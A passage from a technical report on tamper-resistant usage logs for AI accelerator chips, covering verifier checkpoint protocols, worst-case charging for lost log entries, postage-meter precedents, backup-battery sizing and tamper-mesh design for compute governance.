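| Verifier's random number | Replaying an old proof for a chip that the owner has since altered or moved |
| Chip's random number | Replaying an old admission to start the chip without the verifier's knowledge |
| Firmware hash | Running firmware that undercounts |
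| New public key, under both signatures | Slipping in a key that the owner made, then signing false entries with it |
| Last checkpoint and starting total | Restarting the count from zero or from an older total |
| Epoch number | Passing off old entries as new, or leaving out a whole epoch |
| Verifier's signature | Forging an admission |
| Opening entry | Disputing later where the new count began |

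The chip's random number matters because a chip without stored state cannot otherwise recognize an old admission. O'Gara and colleagues describe licenses with rising serial numbers, where the chip rejects any number below the last one it used, but that requires memory that survives a power cut. A random number needs no such memory, and Petrie calculates that a new 128-bit number would have about a 10^-25 chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones. That assumes a sound generator, and Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker biases one.

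Altered firmware could report the hash of the approved version, so a small piece of fixed boot code has to compute the hash and control the identity key. The proof should also state the oldest firmware version that the chip will accept because, as Petrie points out, a flaw in one signed release remains exploitable on every chip that still accepts that release.

If the verifier numbers epochs consecutively, it can detect a missing one. For example, if the owner produces logs for epochs 7 and 9 only, the log for epoch 8 is missing. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations across a cluster, each chip instead generates a random session number and resets its counter to zero after a power cycle. Because the session numbers are random, the verifier can't tell from a list of them whether one is missing.

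The owner can drop the fifth message and claim that the admission never arrived, so the verifier must record the new epoch before sending the admission and assume that the chip used it. The first countdown could allow only ten seconds of computing, so that an honest network failure leaves little computing unaccounted for. The full allowance would follow once the opening entry arrives. The verifier can safely resend the same admission, provided the chip deletes $N_c$ after accepting it once.

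Later checkpoints work in much the same way. The chip signs its latest hash, entry counter and running total, and the verifier signs an acknowledgment that repeats them. The chip refills its countdown only if every value matches its own.

This matching limits what an owner can do with a stolen identity key. The owner can use the key to run software that sends the verifier reports showing an idle chip, but the verifier's acknowledgments will repeat the false totals and the real chip will reject them. The theft helps only if the owner also disables the halt, so that the real chip can keep computing while the software reports for it. If the verifier authenticated its acknowledgments with a secret shared with the chip, an owner who extracted that secret could forge them and would not need to disable the halt. Petrie's 2025 design uses public-key signatures for its licenses to avoid this problem.

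### When the verifier is unreachable or loses its records

A chip that has lost its state cannot start while the verifier is unreachable, because it needs a signature over a random number generated at restart, which nobody can prepare in advance. If a site loses power while the verifier is down, chips that lose their state must wait for both power and the verifier to return.

Petrie's 2025 design addresses network failures with licenses that last for days, which gives operators time to send messages by satellite or carry them on a storage device. A usage log could also have a one-day deadline, but each loss could then hide 144 times as much computing as with a ten-minute deadline. It is better to keep the normal deadline short and let the verifier grant a longer one before planned maintenance.

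Lost records are more dangerous because they can help the owner. Suppose the verifier acknowledges a chip's checkpoint at 1:00 p.m., then rolls its database back to a noon backup. The chip's next checkpoint will correct the record unless the chip has also lost its state. In that case, the verifier will readmit the chip with the noon total, and the owner has no reason to mention the later acknowledgment.

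One remedy is to count the whole gap in the verifier's records against the owner, and let the owner reduce the amount counted by producing a later signed acknowledgment. This gives the owner a reason to keep the acknowledgments and hand them over. After restoring a backup, the verifier should also skip ahead in its epoch numbers so it never issues the same number twice.

Keeping copies on several machines is better still. The *Rollbaccine* system from Chu and colleagues copies disk writes to other machines. It slowed most test workloads by no more than 19%, but it cut throughput by 71% in a mail-server test that constantly forced data onto disk. A verifier's workload resembles that test because it has to store each checkpoint before acknowledging it. But 10,000 chips with a ten-minute deadline need to send only about 17 checkpoints a second, so the overhead should be acceptable.

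The verifier could also publish fingerprints of its records, which would let other parties notice if those records were rolled back to an earlier state. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, offers a model. *No Decision Without a Record* explains that such a log issues a signed promise to include a certificate within a maximum delay, and that auditors can later detect any broken promise.

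Losing the verifier's signing key would be worse than losing its records, because every chip would halt at its next deadline and none could restart. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of such keys in HSMs in several places. A stolen key would let the chips' owner sign acknowledgments and run the chips without reporting anything. To defend against this, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

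### Charging for what the log cannot show

After a loss, the verifier can check any surviving entries with the old public key, but later ones may be missing.

If the verifier ignored the gap, an owner could run a chip for just under 600 seconds, destroy its state before the checkpoint fell due, and resynchronize. If restarting takes a minute, the owner can repeat this about 131 times a day and leave 91% of the chip's capacity unrecorded. The log would contain constant restarts and no work. Cutting the power is enough to destroy the state in plain SRAM, but if the SRAM has a battery, the owner also has to disconnect it or deliberately trip a tamper sensor.

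The remedy is to assume the worst. At each resynchronization after a loss, the verifier raises the total by as much as the chip could have computed since the last checkpoint:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{last}} + R \times D$$

Here $T_{\text{last}}$ is the total at the last acknowledged checkpoint, $R$ is the chip's peak speed and $D$ is the checkpoint deadline. At 10^15 operations per second and a 600-second deadline, the amount added for the missing entries is 6 × 10^17 operations. If $T_{\text{last}}$ was 50 × 10^18, the new epoch starts at 50.6 × 10^18.

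The owner now gains nothing from losing entries, because the new total cannot be lower than the true one. The countdown allows at most $R \times D$ operations after a checkpoint, and the verifier adds that full amount to the checkpoint's total. Surviving entries do not change the amount added, which already includes the operations they record, but they may show what the chip was doing.

The peak speed has to be the chip's fastest rate across all the number formats that the log counts. Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second for 8-bit integers. If the verifier assumed 10^15 for that chip, an owner doing 8-bit work could hide almost half of it.

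If 10,000 chips each lose their state once a day for 90 days, the charge for the 900,000 losses is 5.4 × 10^23 operations. This is about 0.7% of the chips' total capacity of 7.8 × 10^25 operations over the period, because each daily loss is charged as 600 seconds at full capacity. Without the charge, the owner could hide at most this much computation, about a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act. Hiding 10^25 operations in 90 days would take about 19 losses per chip every day.

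A shorter deadline reduces the charge but requires more checkpoints:

| Checkpoint deadline | Charge per loss (operations) | Share of capacity at one loss a day | Minimum checkpoints per second from 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 × 10^16 | 0.07% | 167 |
| 10 minutes | 6 × 10^17 | 0.7% | 17 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^18 | 4.2% | 3 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^19 | 100% | 0.1 |

The verifier can assign an amount of computing to the missing entries, but that doesn't establish what the computing was for. If a rule limits the size of a single training run, the cautious assumption is that all the missing computing went into the largest run on those chips. The verifier also has to account for the possible computing of chips that never come back. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send a regular "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate any chip that stops sending it.

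### What an honest operator pays

For an operator with reliable batteries, the operations added for missing entries are negligible. One hundred battery failures a year among 10,000 chips add 6 × 10^19 operations, or about 0.00002% of annual capacity. If the same chips had no batteries and each lost power once a week, the total added would be 3.1 × 10^23 operations, or 0.1% of annual capacity.

Most of the charge for missing entries would be for work that never happened. Suppose a chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, sends a checkpoint every ten minutes and loses its state halfway between two of them. The missing work is 1.2 × 10^17 operations, and the charge is five times that. An operator far below a legal limit could ignore the difference. But if an operator planned a training run of 9.6 × 10^24 operations over 90 days and each chip lost its state once a day, the recorded total would exceed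 10^25. A faulty power supply that resets one chip 20 times a day would add 14% of that chip's capacity to its recorded total.

A planned shutdown need not leave a gap in the log. Before switching off, the chip can sign a closing entry and erase its log key, after which it cannot compute until it resynchronizes. If the verifier receives the closing entry, it can confirm that no entries are missing.

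The verifier can also use its own clock to reduce the charge. A chip cannot have computed for longer than the time between its last acknowledgment and its new proof of identity. If that time is 220 seconds, the verifier can charge for 220 seconds instead of 600. This rewards operators who send checkpoints often and restart quickly, and it doesn't rely on any clock that the owner controls.

Petrie's 2024 design applies nearly the same rule by granting an allowance in advance. A chip without secure nonvolatile memory would request permission from the regulator at every start, and a signed reply would allow a set number of operations. The chip loses any unused allowance when it switches off. That loss could be large, because Petrie's example license covers 10^15 clock cycles, about a week of computing at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second. With a usage log, each checkpoint replaces the assumed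 maximum with the actual count, so only the last few minutes before the power loss are uncertain.

### Logs that survive crashes

Intruders on ordinary computers can use a similar method, which *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) calls a crash attack. The intruder deletes the incriminating entries and then crashes the machine. A real power failure can also destroy the newest entries, so the loss looks accidental.

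The SLiC logging system encrypts each entry and writes it to a position in the file that looks random to anyone without the key. An intruder cannot tell which entries are the newest, so deleting some of them leaves random holes in the sequence, whereas a crash removes only the latest entries. The verifier can recompute the positions to see whether the missing entries are scattered through the sequence or are only the latest ones.

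This would not stop a chip's owner, who can cause a real crash by cutting the power, which leaves the pattern that SLiC treats as innocent. The owner can also watch the storage continuously. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) showed that an attacker who compares the file before and after each new entry can work out where the entries went and rewind the log.

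Avizheh and colleagues also showed that defeating such an attacker requires at least a small amount of protected memory. Their scheme keeps two keys there, one that changes with every entry and another that changes at random intervals. A crash may interrupt an update to the first key, but the second usually survives and limits how far back the attacker can go. They assume that the attacker can read this memory after the crash. Battery-backed memory is meant to give stronger protection, since it should be empty by the time anyone can read it.

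Their method's counterpart to the checkpoint deadline is a limit, $c$, on how many entries a normal crash can destroy. If the newest surviving entry is number $n$, the verifier treats entries $n-c+1$ to $n+c$ as unreliable. With a limit of 10 and a newest entry of 100, these are entries 91 to 110. The verifier accepts damage within this range as the result of a normal crash, which is reasonable if an intruder attacks once. But a chip's owner can repeat the attack every day, so a usage log has to count this kind of gap against the owner.

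*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) later introduced a log encoding that helps recover data after a crash. It could restore damaged entries for an honest operator, but it would not reduce the usage charged for missing entries, because recovered entries cannot prove that no others followed.

Entries can also disappear without a crash. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* reports that existing tamper-evident systems often drop large numbers of entries under heavy load. This is less serious for a usage log, provided the chip updates its protected total even when it fails to write an entry, because the next entry will then include the unrecorded work.

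### Postage meters: a sealed device in the customer's office

Postal services have dealt with a similar problem for decades with postage meters, which sit in customers' offices, store prepaid money and print proof of payment on envelopes. The postal service has to rely on the meter's records even though the customer has every opportunity to tamper with it.

The US Postal Service requires every postage meter to have two registers, according to its *Postage Meters (Postage Evidencing Systems)*. The descending register holds the money still available, and the ascending register holds the total postage printed. Pitney Bowes' *Cygnus X-2 PSD Security Policy* (2007) adds a control sum, the total money ever loaded, which must equal the two registers combined. If a customer loads $500 and prints $180 of postage, the descending register shows $320, the ascending register $180 and the control sum $500.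 A usage log's running total corresponds to the ascending register, and its countdown resembles the descending one.

Neopost's *Security Policy N30i/N30ig* (2008) describes a remote audit of a postage meter that works much like a checkpoint. The meter signs its register values together with a unique transaction number. Neopost's server checks them and returns a signed reply with the same number, and the meter then resets a timer. If the timer runs out before the next audit succeeds, the meter locks and will do nothing except complete an audit. The meter also waits for the next successful audit before adding newly purchased credit to its register.

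USPS requires customers to reset their meters at least every three months, and a reset that adds no money counts. Pitney Bowes' *USPS Requirements* says that every refill triggers an automatic inspection and that a meter that goes too long without an inspection will display "Inspection Required." The three-month limit is about 13,000 times as long as a ten-minute checkpoint deadline.

Postage meters can go that long partly because their registers survive a loss of power. In the Pitney Bowes device, tampering disables the keys, but the money registers are in nonvolatile memory and under the policy are not to be erased, so the maker may still be able to read the balance after a breakdown. USPS allows a refund only after the maker recovers and inspects the meter and USPS approves the amount. An AI chip that keeps its count only in SRAM has no second record to inspect, so the verifier has to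 use the charge instead.

Prepayment also discourages customers from destroying a meter's record, because they could lose the money they have prepaid. A usage log records computing the owner has already done, so destroying it would benefit the owner unless the verifier counted the missing entries against them.

Remote checks eventually replaced most routine visits. Under the USPS rules, makers had to inspect the oldest type of meter in person every six months. Some newer meters, which could disable themselves, needed a visit every two years. Meters built around a sealed security device needed a visit only in special circumstances.

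USPS was more cautious when it introduced those devices. Its 1998 proposed rule for systems that print postage from a PC, *Manufacture, Distribution, and Use of Postal Security Devices and Information-Based Indicia*, capped the descending register at $500 until USPS had data on reliability and security. For AI chips, the equivalent would be to start with a short checkpoint deadline and lengthen it only after operators had recorded how often chips lose their state and why.

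## Sizing the battery and the memory it powers

A battery that only has to preserve a usage log's state can be very small. The state takes up about 100 bytes, and the current needed to hold it would take decades to empty a coin cell. Intrusion sensors use far more current than the memory, and heat from the accelerator ages the cell even while main power is on. In most designs, the sensors' current and the heat determine the battery's size and placement.

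### Switching between main power and the battery

While the machine is on, the main supply should power the protected memory, not the battery. AMD's *Battery-Backed RAM Key* (2026) describes this arrangement in the Versal, a family of chips built around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), logic that customers configure themselves. A Versal chip keeps a 256-bit encryption key in SRAM and powers it from one of the chip's ordinary supplies. When that supply goes off, the chip automatically switches the SRAM to a separate battery pin.

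In a typical circuit, a comparator monitors the main voltage and controls two transistor switches, one for each supply. A capacitor beside the memory carries it through the changeover. A capacitor of capacitance $C$ can supply a current $I$ while its voltage falls by $\Delta V$ for a time

$$t = \frac{C \, \Delta V}{I}$$

A one-microfarad capacitor can supply 150 nanoamperes for two seconds while its voltage drops by 0.3 volts, and the switches need only microseconds. The capacitor also covers a momentary loss of contact in the battery holder when somebody knocks the server. If the battery also runs sensors at 10 microamperes, the capacitor lasts only 30 milliseconds, so a design with sensors needs a larger one.

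The circuit must also stop the main supply from pushing current into a non-rechargeable lithium cell, because that could make the cell leak or burst. Analog Devices' *Lithium Coin-Cell Batteries* (2002) notes that Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing body, requires this protection.

A lithium coin cell delivers about 3 volts, but the battery pin on one Versal series accepts only 1.2 to 1.5 volts, according to AMD's *Recommended Operating Conditions* (2026). A regulator can lower the voltage, but one that draws half a microampere would use three times as much current as the memory. AMD's *Encryption Key Battery Backup Circuit* (2022) describes one of the company's evaluation boards, which instead uses a 1.5-volt rechargeable cell charged from a 1.8-volt supply through a diode.

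A low-battery alarm based on voltage comes late. According to Analog Devices, a lithium coin cell has nearly the same voltage at the end of its life as when it was new, so its remaining charge is hard to judge. The Geode SC1200, an older embedded processor, has a status bit that clears when the backup voltage falls too low. AMD warned that the memory contents are then questionable, though they may still be correct. A usage log should treat this condition as a complete loss of state and erase everything, because partly decayed memory could hold an intact log key alongside a corrupted counter.

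The verifier can give an earlier warning by estimating the charge left in the cell. The checkpoints show roughly how long each chip has been off, so the verifier can multiply that time by the chip's battery current and subtract the result from the cell's capacity. For a new chip, it would count from the day the factory connected the battery.

The simplest way to change a battery without losing state is to do it while main power is on. For a change with the power off, AMD's Geode SC3200 data book suggests a supercapacitor of 0.047 to 0.47 farads. At a draw of 10 microamperes, capacitors in this range would take between 47 minutes and 7.8 hours to fall from 3.0 to 2.4 volts, or less with their own leakage. Two battery holders, each with its own diode, would also let a technician replace one cell at a time.

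The battery holder should be outside the sealed enclosure, because reaching it inside would trigger erasure. In the IBM 4764, a hardware security module, the batteries sit on the main circuit board and a cable carries their power into the sealed part, according to its security policy (IBM, 2005). The later 4769 holds its batteries on a separate card (IBM, 2021). An owner who removes the batteries while the machine is off only destroys the state. An owner could also try feeding in an abnormal voltage, so the 4764's protection circuit monitors the supply voltage.

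### How much current the memory needs

FPGA data sheets show that a small key memory needs very little current, even on fairly recent manufacturing processes. Xilinx's *Virtex UltraScale+ FPGA Data Sheet* (2021) lists a maximum of 150 nanoamperes at 1.2 volts for chips made on a 16-nanometer process. The *Versal Prime Series Data Sheet* (2025) from AMD, which has since bought Xilinx, lists a maximum of 160 nanoamperes at the same voltage for chips made on a 7-nanometer process.

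Both figures are for 25 °C and the lowest convenient voltage. The Versal's current doubles to 320 nanoamperes at 1.5 volts, and the Virtex's reaches 650 nanoamperes at 1.89 volts. Most of the larger Virtex chips consist of several regions. Xilinx tells designers to multiply the current by the number of regions, so a chip with four regions could draw 600 nanoamperes at 1.2 volts.

These memories hold 256 bits, but the log state described earlier takes 800. If the current grows in proportion to the memory, keeping the log state would take 0.5 microamperes, or 0.66 with a 256-bit identity key added. These estimates are probably too high, because some of the current powers circuits that would not have to grow with the memory.

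A battery-backed clock draws more current than the memory. Turning on the Versal's clock raises the maximum current at 1.2 volts from 160 to 1,360 nanoamperes. A usage log doesn't need a clock, because its countdown runs on the accelerator's clock cycles and the verifier keeps its own time.

Leakage also rises with temperature. By a common rule of thumb it doubles every 10 °C, so 0.5 microamperes at 25 °C would become 8 at 65 °C. For one microcontroller with its clock running on backup power, Microchip's *Power Consumption* lists a maximum of 600 microamperes at 105 °C and 1 milliampere at 125 °C.

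This has a limited effect on the battery. An accelerator is hot only while it runs on main power, and the battery takes over as the chip starts to cool. Drawing 1 milliampere for ten minutes while the chip cools would use 0.17 milliampere-hours (mAh), less than a thousandth of an ordinary coin cell's charge. A chip that lost power every week would use about 4% of the cell's charge this way each year. Storage in a hot warehouse is worse for the battery, since the chip may sit there for months.

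Designers should calculate battery life from the maximum current, because the typical figure can be far too optimistic. Microchip's *Deep Sleep Current Consumption DC Electrical Specifications* lists a typical current of 1.17 microamperes for a microcontroller that retains its backup memory, but a maximum of 12.69 microamperes over a temperature range that extends to 85 °C. The same coin cell would last 22 years at the typical current but two years at the maximum.

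### How long a coin cell lasts

A simple estimate of battery life is

$$L = \min\left(\frac{C}{f \, I},\; S\right)$$

where $C$ is now the cell's capacity, $I$ is the current the circuit draws from it, $f$ is the fraction of the time that main power is off, and $S$ is the cell's shelf life. The product $f I$ is the average current. Panasonic's *CR2032* (2026) gives a capacity of 225 mAh for the 20-millimeter coin cell found in many PCs. If a device stayed unplugged the whole time ($f = 1$), such a cell would last as follows, ignoring shelf life:

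| What the battery powers | Current (microamperes) | Life unplugged | Share of the cell used in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key memory | 0.15 | 171 years | 0.6% |
| 800-bit log state (estimate) | 0.5 | 51 years | 2% |
| 256-bit key memory and clock | 1.36 | 19 years | 5% |
| Log state and sensors (assumed) | 10 | 2.6 years | 39% |
| Microcontroller retaining 1 kilobyte (maximum) | 60 | 5 months | All of it |

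The last current comes from Microchip's *MCU Backup Current Consumption*, which covers temperatures up to 105 °C. The same microcontroller draws at most 22 microamperes when it retains no memory.

In the first two rows, the battery lasts for its shelf life. Suppliers give very different figures for this. Canford's *CR2032* gives five years at room temperature. Murata states that its cells lose less than 1% of their capacity a year at room temperature, which would leave at least 90% after a decade. Losing 1% a year drains a 225 mAh cell as fast as a constant current of 0.26 microamperes, which is more than the key memory uses.

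The sensor current is an assumption, and it depends on how often the sensors take readings. A circuit that draws 100 microamperes for one millisecond in every ten averages 10 microamperes. Checking once every 100 milliseconds would reduce the average to 1 microampere and extend the cell's unplugged life from 2.6 years to 26, ignoring the limit set by its shelf life. But it would leave gaps of 99 milliseconds in which an attacker might cut something undetected.

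At 10 microamperes, a year in a warehouse uses 39% of the cell. Makers of ordinary battery-backed parts avoid this by disconnecting the battery until the customer first applies main power. A security device can't do that if the factory has already loaded its keys. IBM's 4764, for example, has tamper protection from the moment it leaves the factory, so its battery has to work throughout shipping and storage. Loading the keys at the customer's site would let the battery stay disconnected until then, but the sensors could not detect whether someone had altered the chip on the way.

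Once the device is in service, its battery supplies very little charge. A chip that has main power 99.9% of the time is off for about nine hours a year. Even with sensors running, it draws 0.09 mAh in that time, or 0.04% of the cell's capacity. Without the shelf-life limit, the formula gives a battery life of about 2,600 years.

This assumes that the circuit isolates the battery while main power is on. On the microcontroller with the hot-leakage figures above, the battery may still supply up to 5 microamperes in normal operation, which would empty a 225 mAh cell in about five years. Analog Devices warns that traces of salt left on the circuit board by manufacturing can also drain the battery, leaking as much current as the memory was designed to use. A 10-megohm leakage path across a 3-volt cell, for instance, carries 0.3 microamperes, twice what the key memory draws.

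Analog Devices says its battery-backed memories and clocks are typically specified to last ten years without main power, and calls that prediction conservative. A device with sensors that draw 10 microamperes would need 876 mAh to last as long, or about four CR2032 cells. A maker could therefore offer a ten-year battery life for a device that stays plugged in, using a cell that would run out within three years without main power. A buyer should ask whether a stated battery life assumes the device is plugged in.

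### Heat ages the cell while the machine is on

Heat drives electrolyte, the liquid a cell needs for its reaction, out through the seal around the cell's edge. Isolating the battery doesn't stop this. In a data center, main power is on and the accelerator is hot nearly all the time, so heat can use up far more of the cell than powering the memory and sensors does.

A fixed shelf life is a poor way to account for this loss. Analog Devices explains that manufacturers fill a cell with its ingredients in matching amounts, so electrolyte that escapes has the same effect as electrolyte used to produce current. The two rates of loss add up:

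$$\frac{1}{L} = \frac{1}{L_{\text{load}}} + \frac{1}{L_{\text{heat}}}$$

In one of its examples, a 120 mAh cell at 60 °C supplies 1.2 microamperes half the time. The load alone would empty the cell in 22.8 years and heat alone in 19.1. Together they empty it in 10.4 years, so using the smaller number would overestimate the cell's life. At 25 °C, with the same current flowing all the time, the load alone would empty it in 11.4 years, and heat reduces this only to 10.9.

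Analog Devices' *Battery Life Calculator for RTCs* gives enough information to estimate the effect at other temperatures. It starts from the time in which 1% of cells fail at 110 °C, which is 1,350 hours for one common type of coin cell (CR) and 1,900 hours for another (BR). It then applies the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical processes speed up with temperature:

$$t(T) = t_{110} \, \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T} - \frac{1}{383}\right)\right]$$

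Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, $E$ is 1 electronvolt and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $8.62 \times 10^{-5}$ electronvolts per kelvin. For 16-millimeter cells, this works out as follows:

| Cell temperature | CR cell, time to 1% failures | BR cell, time to 1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 43 years | 60 years |
| 60 °C | 15 years | 20 years |
| 70 °C | 5.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 85 °C | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

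The longer lives are extrapolations and may be quite inaccurate. The equation implies that a cell loses electrolyte about 60 times as fast at 60 °C as at 25 °C, but the heat-limited lives in the company's 2002 examples differ by a factor of only 12. The figures for hotter cells agree somewhat better with other evidence. STMicroelectronics' *ZEROPOWER CAPHAT Package Battery Life Calculation* gives lives of more than 20 years at 60 °C and 11 years at 70 °C for some of its battery-backed memories. The typical and worst-case lives at 70 °C are identical, which suggests that heat limits them, because they would differ if current were the limit.

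A difference of ten degrees can therefore determine whether a cell outlasts the accelerator. A device with sensors that spends a year in a cool warehouse uses 39% of its CR cell's charge. If the device then goes into a server where the cell stays at 60 °C, the remaining charge lasts about nine years. At 70 °C it would last a little over three years, which is probably less than the accelerator's working life.

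The best place for the cell is at the end of the server where cool air enters, as far from the accelerator's heat sink as the wiring allows. A longer battery wire adds little risk, because it carries no data and cutting it has the same effect as removing the battery.

### Choosing a cell

Of the two coin cells in the table of failure times, the CR type contains manganese dioxide and the BR type contains a carbon-fluorine compound. Panasonic's *Introduction of coin type primary lithium batteries high temperature resistance* (2022) rates CR cells higher for voltage during discharge and BR cells higher for long-term use and for storage above 60 °C. Panasonic also makes BR cells that work at up to 125 °C. In an earlier edition of its *CR2032* data sheet, Panasonic allows temperatures up to 85 °C but asks customers to consult the company if they expect 70 °C or more.

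Lithium thionyl chloride cells, common in utility meters, store much more energy. An AA-size cell holds roughly 2,400 mAh at 3.6 volts and loses about 1% of its charge a year at room temperature. During long periods at low current, a film builds up on the lithium, which can make the voltage dip when the load suddenly rises. A capacitor can cover these dips when the sensors take readings in short bursts. Operators may not want these cells beside expensive hardware, because the contents are corrosive and toxic and a cell can burst if short-circuited or overheated.

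Rechargeable lithium coin cells have much less capacity because they only have to last from one outage to the next. Analog Devices' *Calculating ML Cell Life for an RTC Backup Operation* calculates their total backup time by multiplying the capacity by the depth of each discharge and the number of discharges the cell can withstand, then dividing by the load. A 2.2 mAh cell that can withstand an assumed 1,000 discharges of 10% each would supply 10 microamperes for a total of 22,000 hours. That is nearly as long as a CR2032 would last, but the rechargeable cell could run for no more than nine days between charges. Some rechargeable cells can also survive the oven used to solder parts to a circuit board, which destroys an ordinary lithium coin cell in one pass.

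Supercapacitors store the least energy, but they work without a chemical reaction and can be recharged a very large number of times. They lose their charge quickly, and heat gradually dries them out and reduces their capacitance.

The table compares these options at 10 microamperes, the assumed current with sensors running. It leaves out self-discharge.

| Power source | Capacity | Time unplugged | Usual upper temperature | How it fails |
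|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR2032 coin cell | 225 mAh | 2.6 years | 70 to 85 °C | Electrolyte escapes; voltage drops only near the end |
| BR2330A coin cell | 255 mAh | 2.9 years | 125 °C | As for CR2032, but more slowly |
| BR2477A coin cell | 1,000 mAh | 11 years | 125 °C | As for BR2330A |
| Lithium thionyl chloride, AA size | About 2,400 mAh | 27 years | About 85 °C | Voltage dips after long rest; can burst if abused |
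| Small rechargeable coin cell | 2.2 mAh | 9 days | About 60 °C | Wears out with repeated deep discharges |
| Supercapacitor, 0.47 farads | 0.08 mAh | 8 hours | 70 to 85 °C | Gradually loses capacitance |

For a chip with sensors that must keep working through shipping and storage, the BR2477A looks like the best fit. It tolerates heat and would last 11 years with the chip unplugged. It is 24.5 millimeters across and 7.7 millimeters thick. The high-temperature BR cells can supply only 30 microamperes continuously, so they would not suit the 60-microampere microcontroller in the earlier table.

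If the sensors need to work only after the chip enters service, a rechargeable cell or supercapacitor would cover most power cuts and would not need scheduled replacement. The chip would arrive without its state and resynchronize on installation, which a new chip has to do anyway. But an owner could then disable the sensors by leaving the chip unplugged until the charge ran out, which would remove much of the protection that justified adding a battery.

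### On the accelerator die or beside it

The protected memory can go in an always-on section of the accelerator die or on a small companion chip made with an older process. The usual objection to using the accelerator die is leakage, because fast transistors let some current through even when switched off. Xilinx lists a typical idle current for the main logic of 2.3 amperes in its smallest Virtex UltraScale+ chip and 21 amperes in its largest, while a CR2032 coin cell can supply only 0.2 milliamperes continuously. The always-on section therefore needs its own supply, with switches that completely disconnect it from the unpowered logic around it.

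The figure of 160 nanoamperes for the 7-nanometer Versal shows that this can work. Its battery-backed memory runs at 1.2 to 1.5 volts, while the main logic runs at 0.70 to 0.88. This suggests that AMD built the memory from the larger transistors with thicker insulation that chips use for their external connections. These transistors leak much less, and the extra space they take up hardly matters for 800 bits. The newest AI accelerators use finer processes than the Versal, so a designer would still need to measure the leakage on the chosen process.

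A companion chip avoids most of the leakage problem and can monitor the sensors while the accelerator is off. Suitable parts already exist for payment terminals and similar equipment. The DS3645 from Analog Devices combines 4 kilobytes of key memory with tamper inputs, a temperature sensor and an automatic switch to an external battery. A related part described in Maxim Integrated's *DeepCover Security Manager with I2C Interface and 1KB Nonimprinting Battery-Backed Encryption Key* also has a battery monitor. It does not clear its 64 bytes of general-purpose memory after tampering, so a designer would have to store the log key elsewhere.

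The drawback is that the accelerator has to report how much computing it has done over a link to the companion chip, and an owner who can alter those messages can make the companion chip sign a false total. Werling and colleagues' attacks on PCs show how cheaply someone can interfere with such wires. Encrypting and authenticating the messages helps, but the accelerator then needs its own secret that survives a power cut, probably stored in fuses, and an owner might extract it while the chip is unpowered. Mounting the companion die inside the accelerator's package would make the wires much harder to reach.

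The memory could also stay on the accelerator, with a companion chip that only watches the sensors and controls the memory's power. In Cryptech's open-source HSM design, a tamper circuit similarly controls the supply to a separate key memory of about 1,024 bits. No usage data would cross the link between the chips, so the owner could not falsify a count in transit. However, an owner who connected another power source to the memory's supply wire could preserve the secrets after the tamper circuit cut the power. That wire would have to run inside the protected enclosure, and the companion chip should also send an explicit erase command.

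Cryptech's key memory can be small because it holds only one key, which encrypts a larger store of keys kept elsewhere. A usage log can protect additional secrets in the same way, but its counter and latest hash must stay in the powered memory, since encryption alone does not prevent someone from restoring an older copy of the log.

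## Detecting intrusion: meshes, covers and sensors

The battery preserves the log's state even while the owner is breaking in. Someone who removed the lid with the power on could copy the log key and use it to sign false logs. They could also write an old hash and counter back into the SRAM and restore the matching copy of the log. If they cut the wire that triggers erasure, they would have plenty of time to do either.

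Reading a few hundred bits inside a chip takes laboratory equipment. A focused ion beam can cut and add wires far thinner than a hair, and a laser shone through the back of the silicon can show which transistors are switching. Chip makers use these tools to find faults, and commercial laboratories sell their use as a service. The device therefore has to detect an intruder and erase its secrets before any tool reaches the secrets.

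### How a tamper mesh works

A tamper mesh is a long, fine conductor folded back and forth over a surface, with a circuit that checks it for breaks. For example, a panel 10 centimeters square, covered with copper lines 0.1 millimeters wide and 0.1 millimeters apart, has 500 lines joined end to end into a conductor 50 meters long. A hole 0.3 millimeters wide drilled anywhere in the panel severs at least one line, but a needle thinner than 0.1 millimeters can pass between two lines. Designers can add a second layer whose lines cover the gaps in the first, which leaves no straight path through.

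The resistance of the conductor is

$$R = \frac{\rho L}{w t}$$

where $\rho$ is the resistivity of copper, $L$ the length, $w$ the width and $t$ the thickness. With copper 18 micrometers thick, this gives about 470 ohms. If a drill severs a line, the current stops, which engineers call an open. If a metal tool joins two lines, the current takes a shorter path and the resistance falls, which is a short.

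A careful attacker can avoid breaking the circuit by soldering a wire between two points on the conductor before cutting the stretch between them. Bypassing 10 centimeters lowers the resistance by only 0.2%, or about one ohm. A threshold tight enough to detect this would trigger constant false alarms, because copper's resistance changes by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so cooling the panel by half a degree would lower the resistance as much as the attack does.

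One solution is to compare two conductors. The designer splits the 50 meters into two interleaved halves, connects them in series across a supply voltage $V$, and measures the voltage at the midpoint. This voltage stays at $V/2$ as the panel warms, because both halves warm together. If an attacker bypasses a fraction $s$ of one half, the midpoint voltage shifts by about $Vs/4$. With a 3-volt supply, bypassing 10 centimeters of a 25-meter half (0.4%) shifts it by 3 millivolts, which a 1.5-millivolt threshold would detect. Cutting a line shifts it by 1.5 volts. Bypassing equal lengths of both halves would leave the voltage unchanged, so there is good reason to use more than two conductors and keep the layout secret.

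A mesh can also detect intrusion by measuring capacitance, the amount of charge that neighboring conductors store at a given voltage. Petrie and Aarne mention designs that measure it on a conductor laid out in a serpentine pattern. Capacitance depends on the spacing of the lines and on whatever is near them, so a metal probe or a lifted corner can change it before anything breaks, and so can moisture.

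At 3 volts, the 470-ohm conductor draws 6.4 milliamperes, so the circuit has to measure it in short bursts. Measuring for 10 microseconds in every 10 milliseconds reduces the average to 6.4 microamperes, close to the sensor current assumed in the battery estimates.

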